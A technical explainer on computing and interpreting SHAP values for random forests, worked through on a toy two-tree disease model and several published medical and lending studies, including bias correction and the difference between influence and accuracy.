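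The forest has $2m-1$ trees, so it needs $m$ yes votes to answer yes, and it gets them only if the switch is on and every condition holds. In the case being explained, every feature is 1, and in the background row, every feature is 0. Mixtures of these two records include every possible assignment of the variables. Turning on the switch changes the label from no to yes when an assignment satisfies all the conditions, and otherwise changes nothing. The switch's SHAP value is therefore above zero if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise. A program that could always compute this value quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

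The trees in this forest are tiny, with at most four features each, so the difficulty comes entirely from the majority vote. Switching to a soft vote doesn't make the label easier to explain. Every leaf in the construction gives a definite yes or no, so averaging the trees and choosing the likelier class produces the same labels as counting votes.

Some kinds of SHAP value are hard to compute even when the forest averages its trees. Marzouk and colleagues' summary of known results lists conditional SHAP as NP-hard even for a single decision tree when the probabilities come from a dataset. Single-baseline and interventional values for averaged trees are tractable, even when a hidden Markov model, a compact description of how the features vary together, replaces the list of background rows.

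For a scikit-learn random forest, the shap package's values add up to the class probability, not to the label. TreeSHAP can also explain the vote shares that R's randomForest package returns.

Someone who needs to explain the label itself still has options, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can run the forest on every one. With more features, KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, can estimate the values from a sample of subsets, though without a guarantee of accuracy.

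## Explaining one prediction

For the patient with both symptoms, a local explanation consists of the base value of 22.5%, +32.5 points for Cough and +30 for Fever. The waterfall plot, one of several ways the shap library can draw these numbers, is documented on SHAP's *waterfall plot* page. It starts at the bottom with the base value, and each row above adds one feature as a bar, red and pointing right if it raises the output, blue and pointing left if it lowers it. The largest contributions are at the top, so Fever first raises the prediction from 22.5% to 52.5%, and Cough then raises it to 85%.

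The 52.5% in the middle of the plot is a running total, not a prediction for any patient. It differs from the forest's average output for patients with a fever, which is 42.5%, because each step in the plot is a feature's contribution averaged over both orders of adding the features.

A force plot lays the same bars end to end along one horizontal line. Red bars on the left show features that raise the output, blue bars on the right show features that lower it, and the two sets meet at the prediction. This patient's force plot has two red bars and no blue ones. A third option, the decision plot, draws the running total as a line, which makes it easier to put several patients on one chart.

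### Units and classes

A scikit-learn forest's SHAP values are in probability units, which are easiest to read as percentage points. According to SHAP's documentation, the tree explainer returns one set of values for each class. For the class "no disease", our patient's base value is 77.5%, Cough gets −32.5 and Fever gets −30, for an output of 15%. With two classes, the second set is always the first with its signs reversed. With three or more, this no longer holds, but each feature's values still add up to zero across the classes because the probabilities add up to 100%.

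For XGBoost and LightGBM models, the tree explainer usually produces a single set of SHAP values in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability from 5% to 12.5%, or from 50% to 73%, so bars of the same length can represent different changes in percentage points. An option in the force plot relabels the axis with probabilities but doesn't change the bars. The tree explainer can explain the probability itself if the user supplies background data.

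The choice of unit can even change the sign of a feature's SHAP value. Suppose a model with only one feature gives three-quarters of the background patients a risk of 26.9% (log-odds of −1) and the rest a risk of 99.3% (log-odds of 5). The average is 45% in probability and 0.5 in log-odds. A patient at 50% has log-odds of 0, so the feature gets +5 percentage points in probability but −0.5 in log-odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports such disagreements for logit and probit models, and also finds that the most important feature can differ between probabilities, log-odds and accept-or-reject decisions.

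### Checking the sum

The shap library has a built-in check that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output. It's worth repeating this check by hand for the same case and class, using the probabilities from scikit-learn's *predict_proba*, not the label from *predict*.

The check catches some mix-ups between classes. Adding the "no disease" values to the "disease" base gives 22.5 − 62.5 = −40%, which can't be a probability. Someone who takes both the base and the values from the "no disease" class gets a plausible 15%, and will notice the mistake only by comparing it with the forest's 85% for "disease".

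Old code is one source of such mistakes. Before version 0.45, shap returned a list with one array per class, so *shap_values[1]* selected the second class. It now returns a single array, so *shap_values[1]* selects the second patient and *shap_values[:, :, 1]* selects the second class.

Even correct SHAP values are easy to misread if the classes are coded in an unexpected way. In *Gallstone Classification Using Random Forest Optimized by Sand Cat Swarm Optimization Algorithm*, class 0 means that the patient has gallstones, so negative SHAP values push the prediction towards disease. Low levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, mostly had negative values. A reader who assumed that positive values meant disease would wrongly conclude that low levels mostly pushed the prediction away from gallstones.

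Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity*, present a random forest with a public web page for clinicians. On the page's force plot, blue features push towards "severe" and red ones towards "mild". The page may be plotting SHAP values for the "mild" class, which would explain the colours, but in the paper's dependence plots positive values mean "severe". A clinician who knows the usual colours, or has just read the paper, could easily mistake a warning sign for a reassuring one. Labelling the two ends of the axis "mild" and "severe" would help more than any colour scheme.

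### Compared with whom?

The 62.5 points are the difference between the forest's output for this patient and its average output. Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", and point out that there may be no real case with the average output. The two-tree forest is an example, since its only outputs are 0%, 5% and 85%.

An explanation can compare a prediction with something more relevant than the average over everyone. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the comparison group deliberately. They draw on psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, not with every essay.

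Here is the patient at 85% compared with four groups, using interventional SHAP:

| Comparison group | Base value | Fever | Cough | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training patients | 22.5% | +30 | +32.5 | 85% |
| Patients with a fever, half of whom have a cough | 42.5% | 0 | +42.5 | 85% |
| Patients with a cough, half of whom have a fever | 45% | +40 | 0 | 85% |
| Patients with neither symptom | 0% | +40 | +45 | 85% |

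The patient and the model are the same in every row. On a ward where everyone has a fever, the second row is the useful one because it shows a doctor what distinguishes this patient from the others. Fever's value is zero because all the patients being compared have a fever, not because the forest ignores it.

Merrick and Taly show how the comparison group changes an explanation, using a boosted-tree model of loan defaults at Lending Club. A borrower with a high income scored 0.28, too high to be accepted. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, who averaged 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, the borrower's address 0.03, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio 0.00 each. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, those last three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and recent accounts still contributed the most,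 at 0.11. Both comparisons gave the same main reason, but the first hid three smaller ones because it included other risky applicants.

The base value can also reflect how researchers recruited their cases. In *Leveraging explainable AI for gut microbiome-based colorectal cancer classification*, Rynazal, Fujisawa and colleagues (2023) trained a forest on roughly equal numbers of people with cancer and healthy controls. Its base value is 53%, far above the share of the public with the disease. One patient's output was 73%, so the bacteria in the sample account for 20 percentage points. Rynazal and colleagues write that the SHAP values add up to 0.73, but that total includes the base value. The SHAP values explain how the patient's prediction differs from the average for the study's participants, but a doctor screening the general public would want a comparison with that public.

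Some researchers see this dependence as a defect. In an experiment in *VARSHAP* (2025), changing the model's behaviour for a distant group of cases changed the SHAP values of a case whose surroundings had stayed the same. One feature's value rose and another's became negative. The paper calls this an inherent flaw. Sarpong and Commey reply to such complaints that SHAP values should depend on the comparison, provided the researcher states the comparison and doesn't claim the result is the only valid one. Their view seems right for someone who chose the comparison group on purpose. But an operator who sees the same patient's explanation change after a routine update of the background data will probably think the patient has changed.

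### Choosing and reporting the group

The comparison group should depend on the operator's question. For a rejected applicant, the obvious group is accepted applicants, perhaps only those in a similar position. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives the example of customers with new accounts and no mortgage. Comparing them with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts, may produce explanations that the new customers can do little with.

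A developer reviewing a mistake can use the actual outcome to choose the comparison group. *Do not explain without context* (2021) examines an applicant who defaulted even though the model's prediction was close to the median. The bank wants to know why the prediction wasn't higher, so the paper compares the applicant with other defaulters. Monthly income then matters less, and late payments and the use of available credit matter more. An operator couldn't choose the group this way for a new applicant, whose outcome is still unknown, but could still compare the applicant with past defaulters.

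Comparison with a single reference case is the simplest to put into words. For people without technical training, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) recommends comparing a loan applicant with a "perfect candidate" whose chance of acceptance is 100%. However, there are many possible perfect candidates, and each gives a different explanation.

Narrow groups have a drawback too. A lender could make age disappear from its explanations by comparing applicants only with people of the same age, so it's safer to set the rule for choosing groups before looking at the results.

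A group also has to be large enough. Merrick and Taly calculate the margin of error of an interventional SHAP value like that of any other average:

$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96 \times \text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the two-tree forest, Fever's values computed against individual background patients have a standard deviation of 33 points. With 100 random background patients, the estimate of 30 points for Fever therefore has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way.

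A feature's average contribution can mislead even when it is precise. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210, because its positive and negative values cancelled out. Yet it was the largest contribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons with background cases. Merrick and Taly suggest sorting the background cases into clusters that give similar explanations. For one person with a low predicted chance of a high income, capital gains lowered the prediction by 3 percentage points on average, but by 70 points in comparison with a cluster containing 4.4% of people.

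Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. For a single prediction, the most important are the output, what counts as a feature, the comparison group and its size, and the value function. A caption can cover all of these: "Interventional SHAP values for the probability of disease, in percentage points, compared with all 400 training patients; two features, not grouped." Whoever runs the explainer should also save the background rows, since a different sample can change the explanation, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes.

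### Grouping, shortening and wording

Many programs convert a category such as region into one-hot columns, one for each region, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Explaining each column separately produces odd results. In *Modeling predictors of incomplete antenatal care utilization among reproductive-age women in Ethiopia*, a waterfall plot shows one woman's prediction rising from a base of 0.5 to 0.913. The reasons it lists include not being aged 25 to 34, not living in an urban area and not being from Benishangul-Gumuz, Amhara or Tigray. A single bar for region would make the plot much clearer.

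The easy solution is to add up the columns' SHAP values, which leaves the total unchanged, but the result isn't quite the same as treating region as one feature. Suppose a leaf outputs 60% for patients who are not from region A, are from region B and have a fever, and every other leaf outputs 0%. A patient who reaches this leaf is compared with a background patient from region A who has no fever. The two region columns and fever get 20 points each, so region gets 40 in total. If region is one feature, region and fever get 30 each. The separate columns get extra credit because the tree tests region twice and the program considers impossible patients who come from both regions or neither. Adding up the values is still better than showing the columns separately, but software that switches the columns together avoids this extra credit.

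Plots also omit detail by default. SHAP's waterfall plot has at most ten rows and combines the smallest contributions in the last one. That row shows their sum, so ten features at +2 and ten at −2 would appear as zero. Also showing the number of features and the sum of their absolute contributions would avoid this. The force plot labels only features that make up more than 5% of the sum of all absolute contributions. If 25 features contributed 4% each, it would label none of them.

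Lenders in the United States must reduce their explanation of a credit denial to a short list of reasons. *Interp 9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the rules for credit denials, asks for the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. Lenders therefore can't use conditional SHAP values to cite features outside the model, and a vague grouped label such as "financial profile" is hard to defend.

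A program that writes these lists should rank only the contributions that counted against the applicant. The comparison group also affects which reasons are listed. Comparing the Lending Club borrower with all applicants gives two reasons worth listing, while comparing the borrower with accepted applicants gives at least four.

If the operator needs a written explanation, it should name the comparison group and avoid suggesting what would happen if a feature changed, because SHAP values don't predict that. For example: "The model's estimate of this patient's risk is 85%, compared with an average of 22.5% among training patients. SHAP attributes 32.5 points of the difference to the cough and 30 to the fever."

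### Two patients after spinal surgery

In *Machine learning-based risk prediction model for postoperative abdominal distension after spinal surgery*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,234 patients at a hospital in Shenzhen, 11% of whom developed a swollen abdomen after their operation. They trained a scikit-learn forest with 17 features on 80% of the patients and explained its predictions for the other 247 with path-dependent SHAP. The base value plus the SHAP values matched the forest's probability for every patient to within about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

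The two patients below illustrate high and low predicted risk, near the 90th and 10th percentiles. The contributions are in percentage points, and the "everything else" row is the remainder.

| | Higher-risk patient | Lower-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Patient-controlled pain relief | +4.9 (used) | −3.7 (not used) |
| Surgical drain | +3.0 (placed) | −1.5 (not placed) |
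| Operating time | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| Blood sodium | +1.6 | in the remainder |
| Blood potassium | −0.8 | in the remainder |
| Everything else | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Output | 18.7% | 4.2% |

Pain relief and the drain explain most of the difference between the two patients' predicted risks. Surprisingly, operating time lowers the predicted risk for both. Across the test patients, longer operations generally pushed the prediction down, whereas earlier studies had linked them to more bowel trouble after surgery. Permutation importance couldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. Wu and colleagues concluded that the pattern reflected how their model behaved and was not evidence that long operations protect patients. They suggested interactions, confounding or the small number of cases as possible causes. The last seems quite likely to me, since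 the median operating time was almost the same in patients with and without bowel trouble (150 and 155 minutes), and only 110 training patients had bowel trouble.

The higher-risk patient also shows why an operator needs to know which output a plot explains. The forest estimates this patient's risk at 18.7%, higher than for about nine in ten of the others, but still labels the patient "no distension". A plot full of red bars would look like an error next to that label. With its default rule, the forest flagged only one of the 28 test patients who developed distension.

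The largest bar is also somewhat doubtful. Patients receive the pain relief after surgery, and the records give only the day symptoms began, not the hour. Wu and colleagues therefore can't rule out that some patients already had symptoms when the pain relief started. They advise against using individual explanations to guide care until further studies have validated the model.

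## Explaining the whole forest

A developer or auditor who wants to know how a forest behaves overall can compute SHAP values for many patients and study them together. The two-tree forest has only four kinds of patient, so all its SHAP values fit in one table. The values are in percentage points, and each row adds up to that patient's output minus the base value of 22.5%.

| Patient | Output | Fever | Cough |
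|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 85% | +30 | +32.5 |
| Fever only | 0% | +10 | −32.5 |
| Cough only | 5% | −30 | +12.5 |
| Neither symptom | 0% | −10 | −12.5 |
| Average | 22.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Average ignoring signs | | 20 | 22.5 |

The ordinary average of each feature's SHAP values is zero whenever the same patients serve as both cases and background. Interventional SHAP compares each case with every background patient, and swapping the two patients reverses the sign of every attribution. Since each pair is compared once in each direction, the attributions cancel.

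The usual measure of a feature's importance therefore ignores the signs. Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of feature $j$'s SHAP values over $N$ cases:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\bigr|$$

By this measure, Cough (22.5) is slightly more important to the forest than Fever (20).

### What the plots add to a ranking

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values has one bar per feature, with the longest at the top. It doesn't show whether a high value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction, or how the contributions vary between cases. A bar of 2 points could mean that the feature shifts the predicted risk by 2 points for every patient, or by 40 points for one patient in twenty and not at all for the rest.

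The summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, keeps the individual values. Each feature has a row with one dot per case, placed horizontally by the case's SHAP value for that feature. The dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values, and their colour runs from blue for low values of the feature to red for high ones. In the two-tree forest, Fever's row would have blue piles at −30 and −10 and red piles at +10 and +30.

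*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) shows that a feature with a short bar in a bar chart can still be extremely important for a few people. The researchers predicted deaths over 20 years of follow-up among 14,407 people in an American health survey, using 79 features. Their model used boosted trees rather than a random forest, and its SHAP values are on a logarithmic scale of relative risk. Many medical measurements had a long tail of dots on the right, representing large effects on a few people. These rare large effects always raised the risk because, according to the researchers, there are many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long.

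Blood pressure is an example. In an earlier version of the model, which Lundberg and colleagues trained on 9,932 people from the same survey, age was the most important feature. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had a large effect only for the minority of people in whom it was high. Someone who read only the bar chart could mistake blood pressure for a moderate risk factor for everyone.

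A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and again one dot per case. For blood pressure, the 2020 plot has a bend where the risk starts to climb, which matches the standard medical picture. The dots also spread out vertically, because people with the same reading can have different SHAP values. Colouring the dots by age shows that much of this spread is related to age, with high blood pressure raising the predicted risk more for younger people. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high readings are less surprising in old age, and that high blood pressure may take time to cause fatal complications.

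In the two-tree forest, the dots for patients with a fever would be at +30 if they also have a cough and at +10 if they don't. A partial dependence plot, an older kind of chart, would show only the forest's average output for each value of Fever, which is 42.5% with a fever and 2.5% without. It has no vertical spread, so it doesn't show that the effect of a fever depends on the cough.

These plots work for forests too. *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning*, a Chilean study of deaths among older adults with pneumonia, uses all three with Extra Trees, a method closely related to the random forest. But the trees in the 9,932-person mortality model were at most three levels deep, so no path could combine more than three features. Paths in a full-size forest can combine many more, so its dependence plots may be harder to explain by colouring the dots with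 one other feature.

Analysts can also use SHAP values to group cases. Clustering people by their raw data requires deciding how many years of age equal a given difference in weight. SHAP values don't require this decision because they are all in the units of the model's output. Clustering by them groups people who get similar scores for similar reasons. The groups in the mortality data included people with early-onset high blood pressure and underweight women aged 25 to 35. An auditor could use such groups to choose which individual explanations to read.

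### SHAP interaction values

The vertical spread in a dependence plot shows that a feature interacts with others, but it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from each pair. SHAP interaction values do. For two features $i$ and $j$, Lundberg and colleagues define

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

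Here $S$ is any set of features that excludes $i$ and $j$, and $s$ is its size. The second line measures how much more feature $i$ adds when $j$ is already known than when it isn't. The first line averages this over the sets of other known features and gives half to each member of the pair. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its interaction values is its main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \Phi_{ij}$$

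For the patient with both symptoms, the only possible $S$ is the empty set. The joint part is 85 − 42.5 − 45 + 22.5 = 20 points, so each symptom gets 10. The main effects are 30 − 10 = 20 for Fever and 32.5 − 10 = 22.5 for Cough.

| | Fever | Cough | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 22.5 | 32.5 |

In the mortality model, subtracting blood pressure's interactions left very little vertical spread in its dependence plot. Most of the removed spread came from the interaction with age. The interaction between age and sex was more surprising. Men had a higher predicted risk than women at every age, as the summary plot already showed, but the gap was widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues think men's higher rate of cardiovascular deaths around that age could be the reason.

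The name "main effect" is accurate only when no more than two features interact at a time. Suppose three symptoms add 60 points of risk when all three are known, but nothing alone or in pairs. Each symptom's SHAP value is 20. The formula gives each symptom 15 points for each of its two pairs, or 30 in total, so its "main effect" has to be −10, which corresponds to nothing in the model. The 2020 paper's term for the diagonal entries, "remaining effects", is better, especially for deep forests, where many features can act together.

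### Why one number per feature isn't enough

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, avoid this problem by giving every group of features its own component:

$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_k m_k(x_k) + \sum_{k<l} m_{kl}(x_k, x_l) + \dots$$

Many sets of components add up to the same model, so Hiabu and colleagues add a condition that leaves only one. In effect, each component is what its group of features adds to the interventional value function beyond the components of its smaller subgroups. For the two-tree forest, with a base value of 22.5:

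- Fever's component is +20 if the patient has a fever and −20 if not.
- Cough's component is +22.5 if the patient has a cough and −22.5 if not.
- The joint component is +20 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −20 for patients with only one.

A patient with only a cough gets 22.5 − 20 + 22.5 − 20 = 5%, as before. These components describe the whole forest because Fever's component is the same for everyone with a fever, whatever their other features.

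Hiabu and colleagues prove that, in terms of these components, the Shapley value's equal split of joint parts takes this form for interventional SHAP:

$$\phi_k = m_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_l m_{kl} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}\,m_{1,\dots,M}$$

So Fever's +30 for the patient with both symptoms is 20 + 10, and its +10 for the patient with only a fever is 20 − 10. An operator who sees "+10" can't tell whether the feature had one small effect or two opposing effects that partly cancelled.

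A feature's own component and its share of a joint component can cancel completely. Hiabu and colleagues use the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the first feature's own component is +0.4 and its half of the joint component is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero even though the model uses it.

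They conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation can't be meaningful unless it specifies all the interactions. This seems too strong. Zero is the correct net credit, and it misleads only someone who reads it as "no effect". The example also doesn't depend on correlation. With uncorrelated features, the two parts are +1 and −1 at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, so the net credit is again zero.

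Cancelling also affects global importance. In the two-tree forest, the joint component makes Fever's SHAP value 10 points larger for half of the patients and 10 points smaller for the other half. Fever's mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 20 with or without the joint component. The bar chart would look the same if the forest had no joint component, even though most of the 85% risk depends on having both symptoms.

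One alternative from Hiabu and colleagues ignores the signs of the components when adding up their shares, which gives 30 for Fever and 32.5 for Cough. Another gives the joint component its own bar, so the chart would show Cough at 22.5, Fever at 20 and the pair at 20. The second is more informative because it shows that the interaction matters as much as Fever alone.

A full-size forest is hard to decompose because it has so many components. A path that tests 20 different features involves more than a million of them. Hiabu and colleagues' software is for boosted trees and for random planted forests, a method that can limit how many features interact. The faster algorithm by Liu and colleagues still takes time that grows exponentially with a tree's depth and the number of features it uses. For a deep forest, the realistic choice is to compute the interaction values for pairs of features,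 even though these values include some higher-order effects.

### When the forest learns noise

In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, passenger class and passenger ID. The ID is just a row number, and shuffling it barely changed the spread of its SHAP values. Yet the ID made the second-largest contribution to the prediction for passenger 42, while class came a distant fourth.

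The cause is the search for the best split at each node. Sex can be split in only one way, but an ID that differs for every passenger can be split in hundreds, and one of those splits will often separate the survivors well by luck. Fully grown trees make this worse because near the bottom they split only a handful of cases.

The ID then looks useful on the training cases. A tree's leaves contain the outcomes of its in-bag cases, the ones it trained on, so a chance split on the ID moves the predictions for those passengers towards their true outcomes. For out-of-bag cases, which the tree did not train on, the split moves the prediction in an arbitrary direction. Each passenger is in-bag for about two-thirds of the trees, so explaining the training data with the whole forest mixes the two effects.

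Loecher tested this with simulated data in which the right answer was known. Each dataset had 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five independent features: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature was related to the outcome, but mean absolute SHAP, averaged over 100 forests of 400 trees, was still higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. In another version, only the two-category feature mattered, changing the chance of a "yes" from 35% to 65%, and the bias was strong enough to distort the ranking. Because the features were independent, the problems that correlated features cause for SHAP can't explain these results.

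In simulations reported in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019), SHAP became worse at picking out the relevant features as trees grew deeper. A default scikit-learn forest grows deep trees, so it is more exposed to this bias than the shallow boosted trees in much of the SHAP literature. Even so, computing importance on the training data is common. *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer*, for example, trained its best model on the full dataset and ranked features and pairs by their average absolute values over all the training cases. Its ranking may still be right, but readers can't rule out this bias from the ranking alone.

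### Loecher's correction

Using only out-of-bag cases helps less than one would expect, because the ID still shifts their predictions. It shifts them in the wrong direction as often as the right one, but taking absolute values hides this.

Loecher's method compares the two sets of SHAP values instead. Each case gets one value per feature from the trees that trained on it and another from the trees that didn't. For an informative feature, the two should agree. In a simulation with 240 cases and a stronger signal, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variation in the out-of-sample values for the one informative feature, and 5% or less for each of the others. (This comparison used two separate forests, but Loecher found that in-bag and out-of-bag values from a single forest work about as well.)

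The method then fits a line through the origin for each feature $j$, with slope $\beta_j$, and multiplies the feature's SHAP values by that slope:

$$\phi_{j,\text{oob}} \approx \beta_j\,\phi_{j,\text{in}} \qquad\qquad \phi_{j,\text{shrunk}} = \beta_j\,\phi_{j,\text{in}}$$

An uninformative feature has a slope near zero, so its values nearly vanish, while those of an informative feature hardly change.

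Loecher measured the benefit on simulated data with 50 features, five of which affected the outcome, using forests of 100 deep trees. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Importance score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
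| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.66 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, out-of-bag cases only | 0.73 |
| Shrunk SHAP | 0.89 |

Any measure that favors features with many values was bound to do badly in this test, because the relevant features all had between 2 and 11 distinct values, while the irrelevant ones had up to 51. Shrinking also isn't the only remedy. In a similar test in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) got 0.92 from an impurity score that combined in-bag and out-of-bag cases.

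The correction is riskier for individual explanations. The shrunk values no longer add up to the prediction, so Loecher multiplies them all by whatever factor restores the total. Suppose three features have SHAP values of +10, −8 and +2, with slopes of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.1. The shrunk values are 8, −7.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6 instead of 4. Restoring the total means multiplying each value by nearly seven, which changes the first feature's contribution from the original +10 to +53.

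The forest splits on the passenger ID, so its predictions depend on that feature, but the 2020 paper treated credit for an uninformative feature as a violation of missingness. Loecher's 2023 paper accepts that the "bias" being corrected is a true effect if the aim is to understand the model, and an error only if the aim is to learn what affects the outcome.

The original explanation for passenger 42 was therefore the accurate one. The corrected version attributes to sex, class and age some of the change that the ID produced, which would reassure an operator about a prediction they should doubt. It would be better to remove the ID or require larger leaves, and then explain the new forest. Comparing in-bag and out-of-bag values helps in deciding when to do this, because the forest has overfitted on any feature whose two sets of values disagree.

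### Comparison with the older scores

Impurity importance did much worse than SHAP in Loecher's test, although the two are related. Li, Wang and colleagues showed that a feature's impurity importance in a tree is the average, over the in-bag cases, of its Saabas attribution multiplied by the outcome. In tree A, 80 of the 400 patients have the disease, and Fever's Saabas attribution for each of them is 0.2. The average is 80 × 0.2 / 400 = 0.04, which is exactly how much the Fever split reduces the variance of the outcome, from 0.16 to 0.12. (Gini impurity is twice the variance when there are two classes, so the ranking is the same.)

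Because of this connection, impurity importance inherits the Saabas method's dependence on the order of the splits:

| | Tree A: Fever | Tree A: Cough | Tree B: Fever | Tree B: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Impurity importance | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.0625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tree A treats the two symptoms identically, but Cough gets twice as much importance as Fever because the tree splits on it second. In tree B, Cough matters more than Fever but gets less importance. Counting splits doesn't distinguish the symptoms in either tree. Lundberg and colleagues found that, of the global scores they compared, only mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance ranked Cough first in tree B.

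As with Saabas attributions, much of this averages out in a forest. Averaging over the two trees gives impurity importances of 0.06 for Fever and 0.071 for Cough, the same ranking as SHAP. Loecher and Wu (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, also found that averaged Saabas attributions and SHAP values were extremely similar in real forests, both for single predictions and for global rankings. Someone who only wants to rank a forest's features may therefore gain little from SHAP's extra computation.

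Permutation importance instead measures how much the forest's accuracy depends on a feature. On the Titanic data, it gave the passenger ID almost no importance. Its score of 0.65 in the test with 50 features shows that it can still miss relevant features, perhaps because each one had a weak effect on the outcome.

### Influence is not accuracy

Mean absolute SHAP values can't show that a feature improves a forest's predictions, because the calculation never uses the true outcomes. Replacing every outcome in the test data with a coin flip would reduce the forest's accuracy to about chance but leave its SHAP bar chart unchanged.

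Suppose the passenger ID randomly moves each new prediction up or down by 10 percentage points. Its mean absolute SHAP value is then 10 points, which might put it near the top of the chart. But these random shifts add 0.01 to the average squared error. If 40% of passengers survived, the variance of the outcome is 0.24, so the ID lowers $R^2$ (the share of that variance the predictions explain) by about 4 percentage points.

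Shapley's rule can divide up accuracy as well as predictions. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, use it to split $R^2$ among the features of boosted trees. For feature $j$, the share is

$$\phi_j^{R^2} = \frac{1}{Q_\emptyset}\sum_i \bigl(2\,y_i\,T_{1,ij} - T_{2,ij}\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for case $i$, $T_{1,ij}$ is the feature's ordinary SHAP value, $T_{2,ij}$ is its SHAP value for the squared prediction, and $Q_\emptyset$ is the squared error of always predicting the average. The first term raises a feature's share when the feature moves predictions in the same direction as the outcomes. The second lowers its share for large movements, so a feature that only adds noise gets a negative share. The qshap package doesn't support random forests, but Jiang and colleagues list alternatives that do, including SHAFF, which is specifically for forests, and SAGE, which estimates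 how much each feature reduces any model's expected error.

Lundberg and colleagues' tree explainer can also explain a model's error on each case instead of its output. They tried this on records of 147,000 hospital procedures. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long each procedure would take, then followed it for three more years. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through, the change was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms changed abruptly. Another plot tracked a feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The feature reduced the model's errors at first but eventually increased them, as changes in technology and staffing altered how long procedures to treat the condition took.

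## What a feature attribution does not show about the model

People wrongly infer other things from SHAP values besides accuracy. An operator who sees Fever at +10 points may expect the prediction to fall without the fever. A doctor may assume that a feature with a long bar was essential to the result, or that treating it would help the patient. A developer may expect next month's forest to rank the features in the same order. None of these conclusions follows from the SHAP values, and there is a better way to check each one.

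### What happens if a feature changes

In the two-tree forest, we can switch each symptom on or off and compare the new output with the SHAP value.

| Patient | Output | Fever's SHAP value | Output with Fever switched | Cough's SHAP value | Output with Cough switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 85% | +30 | 5% | +32.5 | 0% |
| Fever only | 0% | +10 | 0% | −32.5 | 85% |
| Cough only | 5% | −30 | 85% | +12.5 | 0% |
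| Neither symptom | 0% | −10 | 0% | −12.5 | 5% |

For the patient with only a fever, Fever has a SHAP value of +10 points, yet removing the fever leaves the prediction at 0%. The 10 points are an average over the two orders in which the features can be added. If Fever is added first, it raises the output from 22.5% to 42.5%. If it is added second, the missing cough has already lowered the output to 0%, and Fever adds nothing.

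An operator who asks what the model would output without the fever already knows the rest of the patient's record, so only the orderings in which Fever is added last are useful to her. These get half the weight in the SHAP value when there are two features, and 1/24 when there are 24. Even in these orderings, SHAP compares the patient with an average patient, not with one who has no fever. For the patient with both symptoms, adding Fever last raises the output by 40 points because half of the background patients also have a fever, but removing the fever lowers the output by 80.

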